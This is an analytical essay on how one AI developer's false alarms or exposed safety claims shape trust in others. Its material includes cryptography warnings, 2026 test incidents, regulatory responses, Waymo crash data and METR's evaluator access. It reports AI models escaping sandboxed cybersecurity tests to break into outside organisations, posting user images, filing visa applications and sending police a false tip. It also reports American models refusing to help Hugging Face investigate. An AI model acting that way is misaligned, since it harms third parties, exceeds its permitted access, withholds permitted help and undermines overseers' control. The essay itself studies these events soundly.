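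An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings, which is a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected tornado deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not belief, so they could not show directly that people had stopped listening. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents' estimates of the ratio were also unrelated to the real figure. The higher casualties are good evidence that false alarms do harm, but it is less certain that they do so by making people stop believing warnings.

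The comparison between tornado warnings and AI warnings works best for a developer's own record. If a company keeps announcing dangers that never arrive, people may respond less to its next warning, even if that warning is right. The tornado study is weaker evidence for spillover between companies. Americans get their tornado warnings from a single public service, so the study can't show whether one forecaster's false alarms would make people ignore another's warnings.

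AI warnings are also much harder to score than tornado warnings. Within an hour or so of a tornado warning, it is clear whether a tornado came, and the warning cannot have prevented it. A developer that restricts a dangerous model may prevent the harm it predicted. Counting every year without that harm as a false alarm would therefore punish companies whose precautions worked, but companies could exaggerate indefinitely if such years never counted against them.

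A high rate of false alarms does not by itself make warnings useless. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Suppose taking shelter costs a family *C* in lost time and trouble and prevents a loss of *L* if a tornado comes, which happens with probability *p*. Sheltering is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is one-quarter, the family should shelter whenever the possible loss is more than four times the burden of sheltering. That is an easy decision if sheltering means half an hour in the basement. The same reasoning supports acting on a doubtful AI warning when the precaution is easy, such as installing overdue security updates. Delaying a useful product for a year is a much greater burden, so a regulator would reasonably want stronger evidence first.

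Giving fewer warnings can also do harm. Simmons and Sutter found that longer advance notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting shorter notice to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Developers who keep quiet because they fear being accused of hype may likewise leave people unprepared.

### The weaknesses that nobody would name

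On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, new encryption methods meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers could read the papers, and judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use. In December, the public had to judge a warning that came with almost no details.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum methods faster, and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A weakness that nobody can exploit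 yet could therefore still expose data encrypted today.

Many readers did not know whether the NSA meant Anthropic's published papers or something else. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery concerned other algorithms already in use, and that it "is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that he would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery.

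The companies explained their part only on December 5, two days after the British confirmation. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were the discoveries the NSA had referred to. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also made the safety claim that the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public".

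Whitehouse's confirmation gave people good reason to believe that the discovery was real. It also ruled out the possibility that the NSA was just repeating Anthropic's published research in more alarming language. The NCSC had no model to sell, and it would damage its own reputation if the discovery turned out to have no substance. By the time the companies came forward to claim credit, two governments had already said the discovery was real.

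But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and in Martin's account Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics. A British check would have given the public a second opinion. But if the NCSC was relying on the NSA's assessment, its statement mostly showed that it trusted the NSA, and anyone who treated the two agencies as independent sources would be counting the same evidence twice.

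The confirmation also didn't show how serious the weakness was. Cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if an attack is faster than its designers intended, even if the attack is still impossible in practice. For example, the best known ordinary attack on P-256, a widely used form of encryption, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹¹⁰ steps, it would be about 260,000 times faster, and many cryptographers would call P-256 broken. But a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to finish it. An attack that slow could be confirmed as new and valid, just like one that let criminals read bank transfers next week.

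Experts therefore disagreed about how serious the discovery was. Soghoian collected their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main types of encryption on the web were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

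News coverage varied as widely. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the NSA's announcement. On the same day, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) blamed the lack of details for increasingly dire speculation online. The companies had not made the most extreme claims, but they could still lose credibility if people remember the rumours as part of the warning.

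By December 5, some people were already calling the coverage overblown, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), a blogger's review of the week. None of them could know whether the weaknesses were minor. The review concluded that nobody had "cracked" encryption as far as anyone could tell.

British and American officials accepted the discovery but responded differently. The office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed with the NSA that the risk was potentially serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). America's standards agency, NIST, said it would bring forward the date for retiring older encryption, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that this deadline had never been optional.

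## When one AI developer's safety claims fail, how do officials treat the rest?

When the cryptography warnings arrived in December 2026, American officials already had reasons to be wary of the companies behind them. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had got into other organisations' computers during testing. Members of Congress, the FTC, the White House and eight state attorneys general had responded, some by pursuing one company and others by making demands of the whole industry.

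These responses could show whether officials hold one AI developer's failures against the others. But they are hard to interpret because both companies had similar failures within months of each other, and most of what became public concerned testing accidents rather than false statements.

### What the companies disclosed

On July 21, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and were apparently looking for the answers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI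 Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from a contractor's test environment and got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

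In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' behaviour. A month later, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the set-up, but also faulted the models for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and for possibly explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, according to SecurityWeek.

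In late September OpenAI admitted to more episodes, including one in which its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) then reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some were failed attempts, and most were not known to have harmed anyone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

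On October 9 Anthropic told the government about another set of incidents. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, but nobody processed them. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

### One company or all of them?

Most of the official responses in 2026 concerned one company.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | Companies covered |
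|---|---|---|
| June | Commerce Department suspends foreigners' access to two models | Anthropic |
| June | Florida sues | OpenAI |
| Summer | FTC investigates risks to consumers | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| July 31 | Chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee writes to the company | OpenAI |
| August and September | Representative Greg Casar demands answers | Anthropic |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | OpenAI |
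| September | British Columbia sues | OpenAI |
| October 9 | White House task force tells developers to report incidents | All |
| October 14 | Eight states sue | OpenAI |

The two June actions against single companies came before OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, so they cannot be reactions to it. The FTC investigation may also have started before the disclosure. The agency told CBS News only that it had begun the investigation "this summer", which could mean before or after that date (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that officials put the start before the disclosure. The New York Post reported in September that the investigation had been going on for months, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*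 (2026).

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop: The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also asked for marketing materials, which would let it compare the companies' claims to customers with their records. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking. If Brinsa is right, OpenAI's disclosure did not cause the investigation, though it may have changed what investigators looked for.

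A senior FTC official had told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). But these demands went to two companies with known incidents, as they would if the FTC were following the evidence about each company. The agency planned to approach other organisations later, including METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026).

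The White House order came closer to treating all developers alike because of what one had done. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had created to handle AI, issued it within hours of Anthropic's October disclosure. Its leaders told every AI company to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. They called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

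*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) called the order the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI developers, but the task force named no penalty for ignoring it. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting six days later, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), although one of its leaders was to build a reporting system.

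### Does anything here count as harm from an overclaim?

The White House order does not meet the condition that the original claim was false. The task force complained of "fraudulent use of government and other systems", but that referred to the model's actions. It did not accuse Anthropic of misleading anyone about safety. Outsiders learned of an incident, mostly from the company responsible for it.

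The order changed how officials treated developers with no incidents, who now had to watch for incidents and report them. It is unclear how many such developers there were. OpenAI had incidents, and the Associated Press reported that other technology companies had also disclosed AI agents going beyond their instructions. For any company with incidents, its own record is enough to explain the new duty.

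A developer with a clean record could fairly say that it acquired a duty because of Anthropic, but the task force may not have trusted that developer any less. It may have chosen one rule for simplicity, as American water-pollution regulators did. The order is therefore better evidence of spillover through common rules than through lost trust. It also responded to an incident rather than an overclaim.

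Other events of 2026 come closer to an exposed overclaim. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident understated how many organisations were affected, but the company corrected it within days and may not have known the full number at first. Anthropic's early judgment that the test set-up was mostly to blame also now looks too favourable, though the company had said it might revise its account.

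Anthropic also reported that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on some traffic for about a year. The traffic consisted of around 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people who were rating its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a serious safety failure. It also made Anthropic's public claim false if the company had said the filters covered everyone, but Anthropic had not necessarily overclaimed if it had promised them only for ordinary customers.

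In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, but OpenAI disputes the accusation (Fortune, 2026).

### What the states allege against OpenAI

The main charge in the eight state lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states say that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged violence and suicide. They accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through measures such as its age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

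The states have not yet proved any of this in court. OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. All the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026). But the watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

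Eight states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people, but their suits should carry much less weight than eight independent investigations as evidence that officials think it overclaimed. The states coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

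If the states win, the cases will meet the conditions on falsity and exposure, but the suits name no other developer. Officials who blamed all AI companies for OpenAI's conduct could have sued several at once. But they may have chosen OpenAI because it is the largest target, so suing one company doesn't show that they trust the others. They say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market.

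OpenAI responded by asking for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did something similar in August, when it settled claims over harm to teenagers and quickly urged its competitors to adopt the safety measures it had accepted. A company that must pay for new safeguards has an interest in making its rivals pay too. Its disgrace could therefore lead to rules for everyone because the company lobbies for them, even if officials think no worse of its rivals. Such rules may also be good policy.

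### The reasons officials gave

Officials have sometimes used one company's conduct to justify demands on others. A week after OpenAI's July disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell raised it at a hearing on AI and telecommunications. She said federal experts must take the lead in testing the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. She also told a witness that the incident had made the need for regulation "abundantly clear" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, transcript).

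Cantwell used one company's incident as grounds for testing every company's models. However, her stated concern was what AI could do, including helping to design biological weapons, and she did not accuse OpenAI of lying in those remarks. She may have called for government testing because she did not trust companies to test their own models, but people could want independent tests of something this dangerous even if every company were honest.

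The White House task force's leaders said that Anthropic's disclosure showed why the government needed the task force and its agreement with the leading developers. They wanted to protect government systems, sensitive information and the public. They also said that innovation was no excuse for compromising public trust. They did not say that Anthropic's conduct had made them doubt other companies' statements.

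Casar (2026) compared Anthropic with OpenAI in his second letter to Anthropic, on September 2. OpenAI had published a full technical report on August 26, so Casar asked whether Anthropic would publish one "of comparable depth", and by what date. He also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs, as OpenAI had. OpenAI's fuller report made Anthropic look worse in this letter, although a company usually looks better when its rival is in trouble.

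Anthropic also told Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the three incidents. He would not accept this claim because, he said, nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate it while the company withheld the logs. He was judging Anthropic by the evidence it had provided, and his objection would have been just as reasonable if OpenAI had never had an incident.

Hawley, by contrast, used a warning from Anthropic's staff as part of his case for investigating OpenAI. In the letter opening his investigation, he noted that three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley evidently found the warning believable enough to cite, even though Anthropic had just disclosed incidents of its own.

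Five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration had treated the two companies inconsistently. They thought it was too passive after the Hugging Face incident but went too far in June when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to CyberScoop. If they are right, officials can distinguish between AI companies and still treat them in ways that don't match their safety records.

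The senators also warned of indirect harm to uninvolved developers. They wrote in the letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that customers might turn to Chinese models if American developers seemed to be "overcorrecting" in response to an opaque government process. They noted that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help. Caution did cause a real problem in that case, but the senators did not show that the June suspension had led to the refusals.

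They also pointed out that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. That could be a contrast effect, but one share price is weak evidence without a comparison to similar companies.

### Were officials reacting to the technology itself?

Officials might have demanded more of AI developers in 2026 regardless of what the companies had said about safety, because the models had become more dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that before the July disclosures, the industry and the administration had spent weeks debating how government should respond to the newest models' abilities. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) traces one bill that senators discussed that summer, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's bill on AI standards, back to November 2023. Klobuchar said at a hearing that they would advance it immediately after the August recess.

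AI companies were also asking for restrictions. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Officials could support rules for the whole industry because they believed him rather than because they had lost trust in OpenAI. They might also want rules while distrusting companies' motives. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, sees such warnings as self-interested and helps to lead the White House task force.

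In the worked example, the regulator could expect more damage from B either because it trusts B less or because it learns that a failure would be more damaging. Exposing A's false claim raised the regulator's estimate of the chance that B's claim was false from 30 to 43 percent. If the regulator multiplies that chance by the damage a failure would do, the expected damage from B rises by a little under half. Suppose instead that A's claims were all honest, but an accident shows that a failure would be twice as damaging as the regulator had thought. The expected damage from B then doubles, although the regulator trusts B as much as before.

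The Hugging Face incident showed that models could break into a real company's systems and that a leading developer's containment could fail. It probably changed officials' estimates of both risks. An official who became stricter with Google afterwards might have done so for either reason.

Officials' responses may indicate whether they doubt companies' statements or fear the technology. Those who doubt the statements would probably ask for evidence, as the FTC did when it requested marketing materials. Those who fear the technology would probably want limits on what companies build, even if they believe the companies' statements. Some of the state suits against OpenAI seek to restrict self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand reflects both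 concerns, because it would limit the technology but let the company remove the limit by providing evidence.

A better test would use a false safety claim that revealed nothing new about what AI can do, such as a company inventing the results of a routine evaluation. If officials then asked other developers for more evidence, fear of new abilities could not explain their request.

### A competitor's failure as a reason to check

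One company's disclosure can also make others safer. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start its review two days later. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three incidents it reported in July. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. Anyone reading a small sample of the records would almost certainly have missed them.

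The review also missed a batch of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR to examine. Anthropic's search eventually covered about 481 million records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A competitor's announcement had led to the first three discoveries, and Casar said that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

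An official who began to doubt Anthropic's containment on July 22, only because of what had happened at OpenAI, would have been right. Anthropic's own incidents had already happened, although Anthropic did not yet know about them. Similarly, one university's failure in the gene therapy trials led officials to discover late reporting at many others. In both cases the suspicion was useful because somebody then checked the records.

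Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A company that searched thoroughly and found nothing deserves more trust than one that has not looked, but outsiders may see the same clean record in both cases.

### Does it pay to stay silent?

Companies that disclose incidents give officials evidence to use against them. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident in their complaints, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Casar first wrote to Anthropic 11 days after its July report. In October the task force publicly criticised Anthropic on the day the company came forward.

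But officials also criticize delay and secrecy. The task force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Anthropic had not told it until October 9 about incidents discovered in late September. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report, which Casar had held up as an example to Anthropic a week earlier. A company that publishes a long but incomplete account may therefore be criticized both for what it admits and for what it leaves out.

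The choice resembles that of Tirole's opportunist. Let *D* be what disclosure costs a company in lawsuits, investigations and lost sales, *C* the cost of being caught after hiding an incident, and *q* the chance of being caught. Staying silent is cheaper if

*q* × *C* < *D*.

If disclosing an incident does a company 10 units of harm and being caught hiding it does 40, silence does less expected harm whenever the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. That chance may be low for incidents like Anthropic's, since the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Companies also have reasons to disclose that this comparison doesn't include, such as a legal duty to the victims or a wish to warn them.

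Spillover affects this choice in both directions. One company's disclosure raises *q* for the others, because journalists and officials start asking whether those companies have had similar incidents. It may also lower *D*, since toy companies that recalled products got less bad press when their competitors were recalling toys too. But if officials treat one company's confession as evidence against the whole industry, its competitors have a reason to discourage it from confessing. They might agree to share less, which would leave each with less evidence about its own weaknesses.

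No good evidence yet shows whether companies that disclose incidents fare worse than those that hide similar ones. A fair comparison is difficult because companies that hide incidents enter the record only if they are caught. The nearest case from another industry is Cruise, which California suspended partly for failing to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. That suggests concealment can lead to penalties, but it isn't evidence of how companies fare when nobody discovers their omissions.

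The companies did not visibly stop disclosing incidents after officials criticised them. OpenAI reported more in September, and Anthropic reported more in October even though the FTC was already investigating it. They may have expected the information to come out anyway, and nobody can count the incidents that other companies chose not to report.

Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would discourage disclosure. Suppose two companies' models misbehave in one of every 100 test runs. A company that examines a million runs will report about 10,000 incidents, while one that examines 10,000 runs will report about 100. The more careful company then looks 100 times worse. Mills' report of tens of thousands of incidents has the same problem, because developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a frightening total.

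According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training and testing, and that it was working on one. The White House order has the same gap. It requires companies to report incidents immediately, but the statement its leaders released does not define an incident or require anyone to search old records. A developer could comply by promptly reporting the few incidents it happens to notice, while a competitor that searches hundreds of millions of records gets news coverage for what it finds.

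## How can a careful developer be believed?

A careful developer and a careless one can both announce that their model is safe, so outsiders can't tell them apart by the announcement alone. The economist Michael Spence described a way around this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see how productive applicants are, but education takes more effort for the less productive ones. If employers require enough education, only productive applicants find it worth getting, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if the applicants learned nothing useful.

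Similarly, a costly signal from a company is an action that would be worth taking only if the company's claims were honest.

### When a disclosure proves something

Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to a developer. To be believed, it must open its test records to outside checkers, which takes 2 units of staff time. The checkers find fault with 5 percent of honest claims and 60 percent of false ones, and a developer they find at fault loses 20 units in sales and penalties. The expected costs are then:

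- Honest developer: 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3
- Dishonest developer: 2 + 0.60 × 20 = 14

Only the honest developer opens its records, because

honest developer's cost < value of being believed < dishonest developer's cost.

Staff time doesn't distinguish the careful developer from the dishonest one, since both would spend it. A safety report that nobody can check therefore proves little, however much work went into it. The two developers differ in their risk of being caught. If the checkers caught only 30 percent of false claims, the dishonest developer would lose 8 units by disclosing, which is too little to deter it from opening its records too. In this example, the checkers have to catch more than 40 percent to deter it.

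A competitor's scandal makes the condition harder to meet. In the worked example with the regulator, A's exposure lowered belief in B from 70 to 57 percent. If outsiders judge a firm that discloses nothing by its industry, winning their full belief now gains it 43 points instead of 30. If 30 points were worth 10 units, 43 are worth a little over 14, so a dishonest developer would also take the risk. A disclosure that was convincing before the scandal may need stricter checkers afterwards.

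### Waymo's change of vocabulary

In January 2021, Waymo began calling its technology "fully autonomous" instead of "self-driving". The company complained in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021) that some carmakers used "self-driving" inaccurately, which could lead people to take their hands off the wheel. Milot (2021), in *Waymo Ditches ‘Self-Driving’ Term in Apparent Dig at Tesla*, read the announcement as aimed at Tesla.

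Waymo's switch from "self-driving" to "autonomous" was a weak signal by Spence's standard, because any company can call its cars autonomous. It also relied on the public learning a distinction that few people made. Waymo had used "fully self-driving" until then. In an earlier post, it had pointed out that the Associated Press stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, allowed both words for the same vehicles. In July 2026 the IIHS, the car insurers' research body, was still using "self-driving" for Waymo's kind of car.

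The change may still have done some good, because a company that avoids a misleading word doesn't add to the confusion. Road safety groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the change. But it gave a doubtful regulator no new evidence about Waymo.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo's crash data come much closer to a costly signal. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, along with the identification numbers of the crash reports it counted, so anyone can recalculate its crash rates. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

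| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

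The result for serious injuries rests on very few crashes. Waymo had about 3, and at the human rate it would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 85 and 99 percent, which is impressive even at the low end. But Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and sets a case aside as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two of those cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 91 percent.

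Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version of the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The IIHS provided a more independent check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and minor scrapes from the crash reports, and found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The advantage was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did 4 percent worse than human drivers.

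The IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and a false figure would distort every rate. Waymo's website also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. But the institute decided for itself which crashes to count, and it found a similar result on injuries.

The crash reports included 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for these Waymo competitors because neither had published its mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this lack of a common measure adds to distrust of the whole field. Not publishing mileage doesn't prove that a company has a bad record, since a small fleet may have driven too few miles for a useful comparison.

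### What critics say about the crash data

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objected that 45 percent of Waymo's reported crashes happened with no passengers in the car, so there was nobody inside to injure. Waymo replied that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including people outside the car (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). The reply is fairly strong, because empty seats can't explain why Waymo also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

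The group also pointed out that about 80 percent of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. Waymo's share is higher because, although it has fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers, the reduction in other crashes is larger. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries when human drivers would have had 169, and 15 injury crashes at intersections when human drivers would have had 404.

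Deaths are harder to judge. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so a company would need around 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does better. Waymo has only just passed that distance, its cars have been in fatal crashes, and the company says it has too few miles to report a separate result for deaths. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman objected in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it was already telling people it saved lives, and his objection is still reasonable where deaths are concerned.

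Others dispute which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans used New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers instead of all drivers, and put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times theirs. That comparison is sensible to attempt, because robotaxis would replace professional drivers. But Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, found that one-third of the report's case rested on a crash in which a Tesla doing 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo. If the report counted three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, allowing for chance alone. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo does worse than a benchmark of 2 crashes, though they are enough to show that it does far better than a benchmark of 58.

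Crash statistics also leave out some of what worries people. Waymo cars have driven past stopped school buses and, during a mass shooting in Austin, blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. Neither would normally appear in the crash reports.

The main limitation for spillover is that the record covers only Waymo. A reply to a reader in Koopman's newsletter says that Waymo's claims are overstated and would not apply to other companies even if they were true. Having its own record helps Waymo, since a regulator who knows the figures has a reason to judge Waymo separately when another company is disgraced. The data may help less with the public, whose impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 even though its published safety record held up.

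### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

AI developers have no equivalent of miles driven, so some have let outsiders test their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and weapons. It judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

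When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic's praise of OpenAI's o3 was better evidence than the same praise from OpenAI, because a competitor has an interest in finding faults. But each company knew that the other was about to publish an assessment of its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. Each also knew its own models and tests better than the other's, and both warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. The tests covered only publicly available models, so they could not be used to check claims about unreleased models or about how well either company protected its systems.

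### METR's desks at Anthropic

In 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR gained much greater access to a developer's private evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval.

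Anthropic can still remove any information that is not already public, which covers almost everything METR learns from its inside access. In return, METR is allowed to say that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

The arrangement was tested soon after, on November 5, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. This matters because very fast progress could outrun safety work. METR published its main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers.

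This reason is believable, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. Outside readers can't tell which is the case, so they have to trust METR's account of what is missing. Unlike Waymo's critics, who can download the company's data and redo the calculation, Anthropic's critics get the opinion of someone who has seen the data.

METR has shown that it will disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

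The number of removals a developer makes from a review is a poor guide to the evaluator's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report. In November Anthropic had less power over publication and removed more, probably because METR had seen much more that was worth removing.

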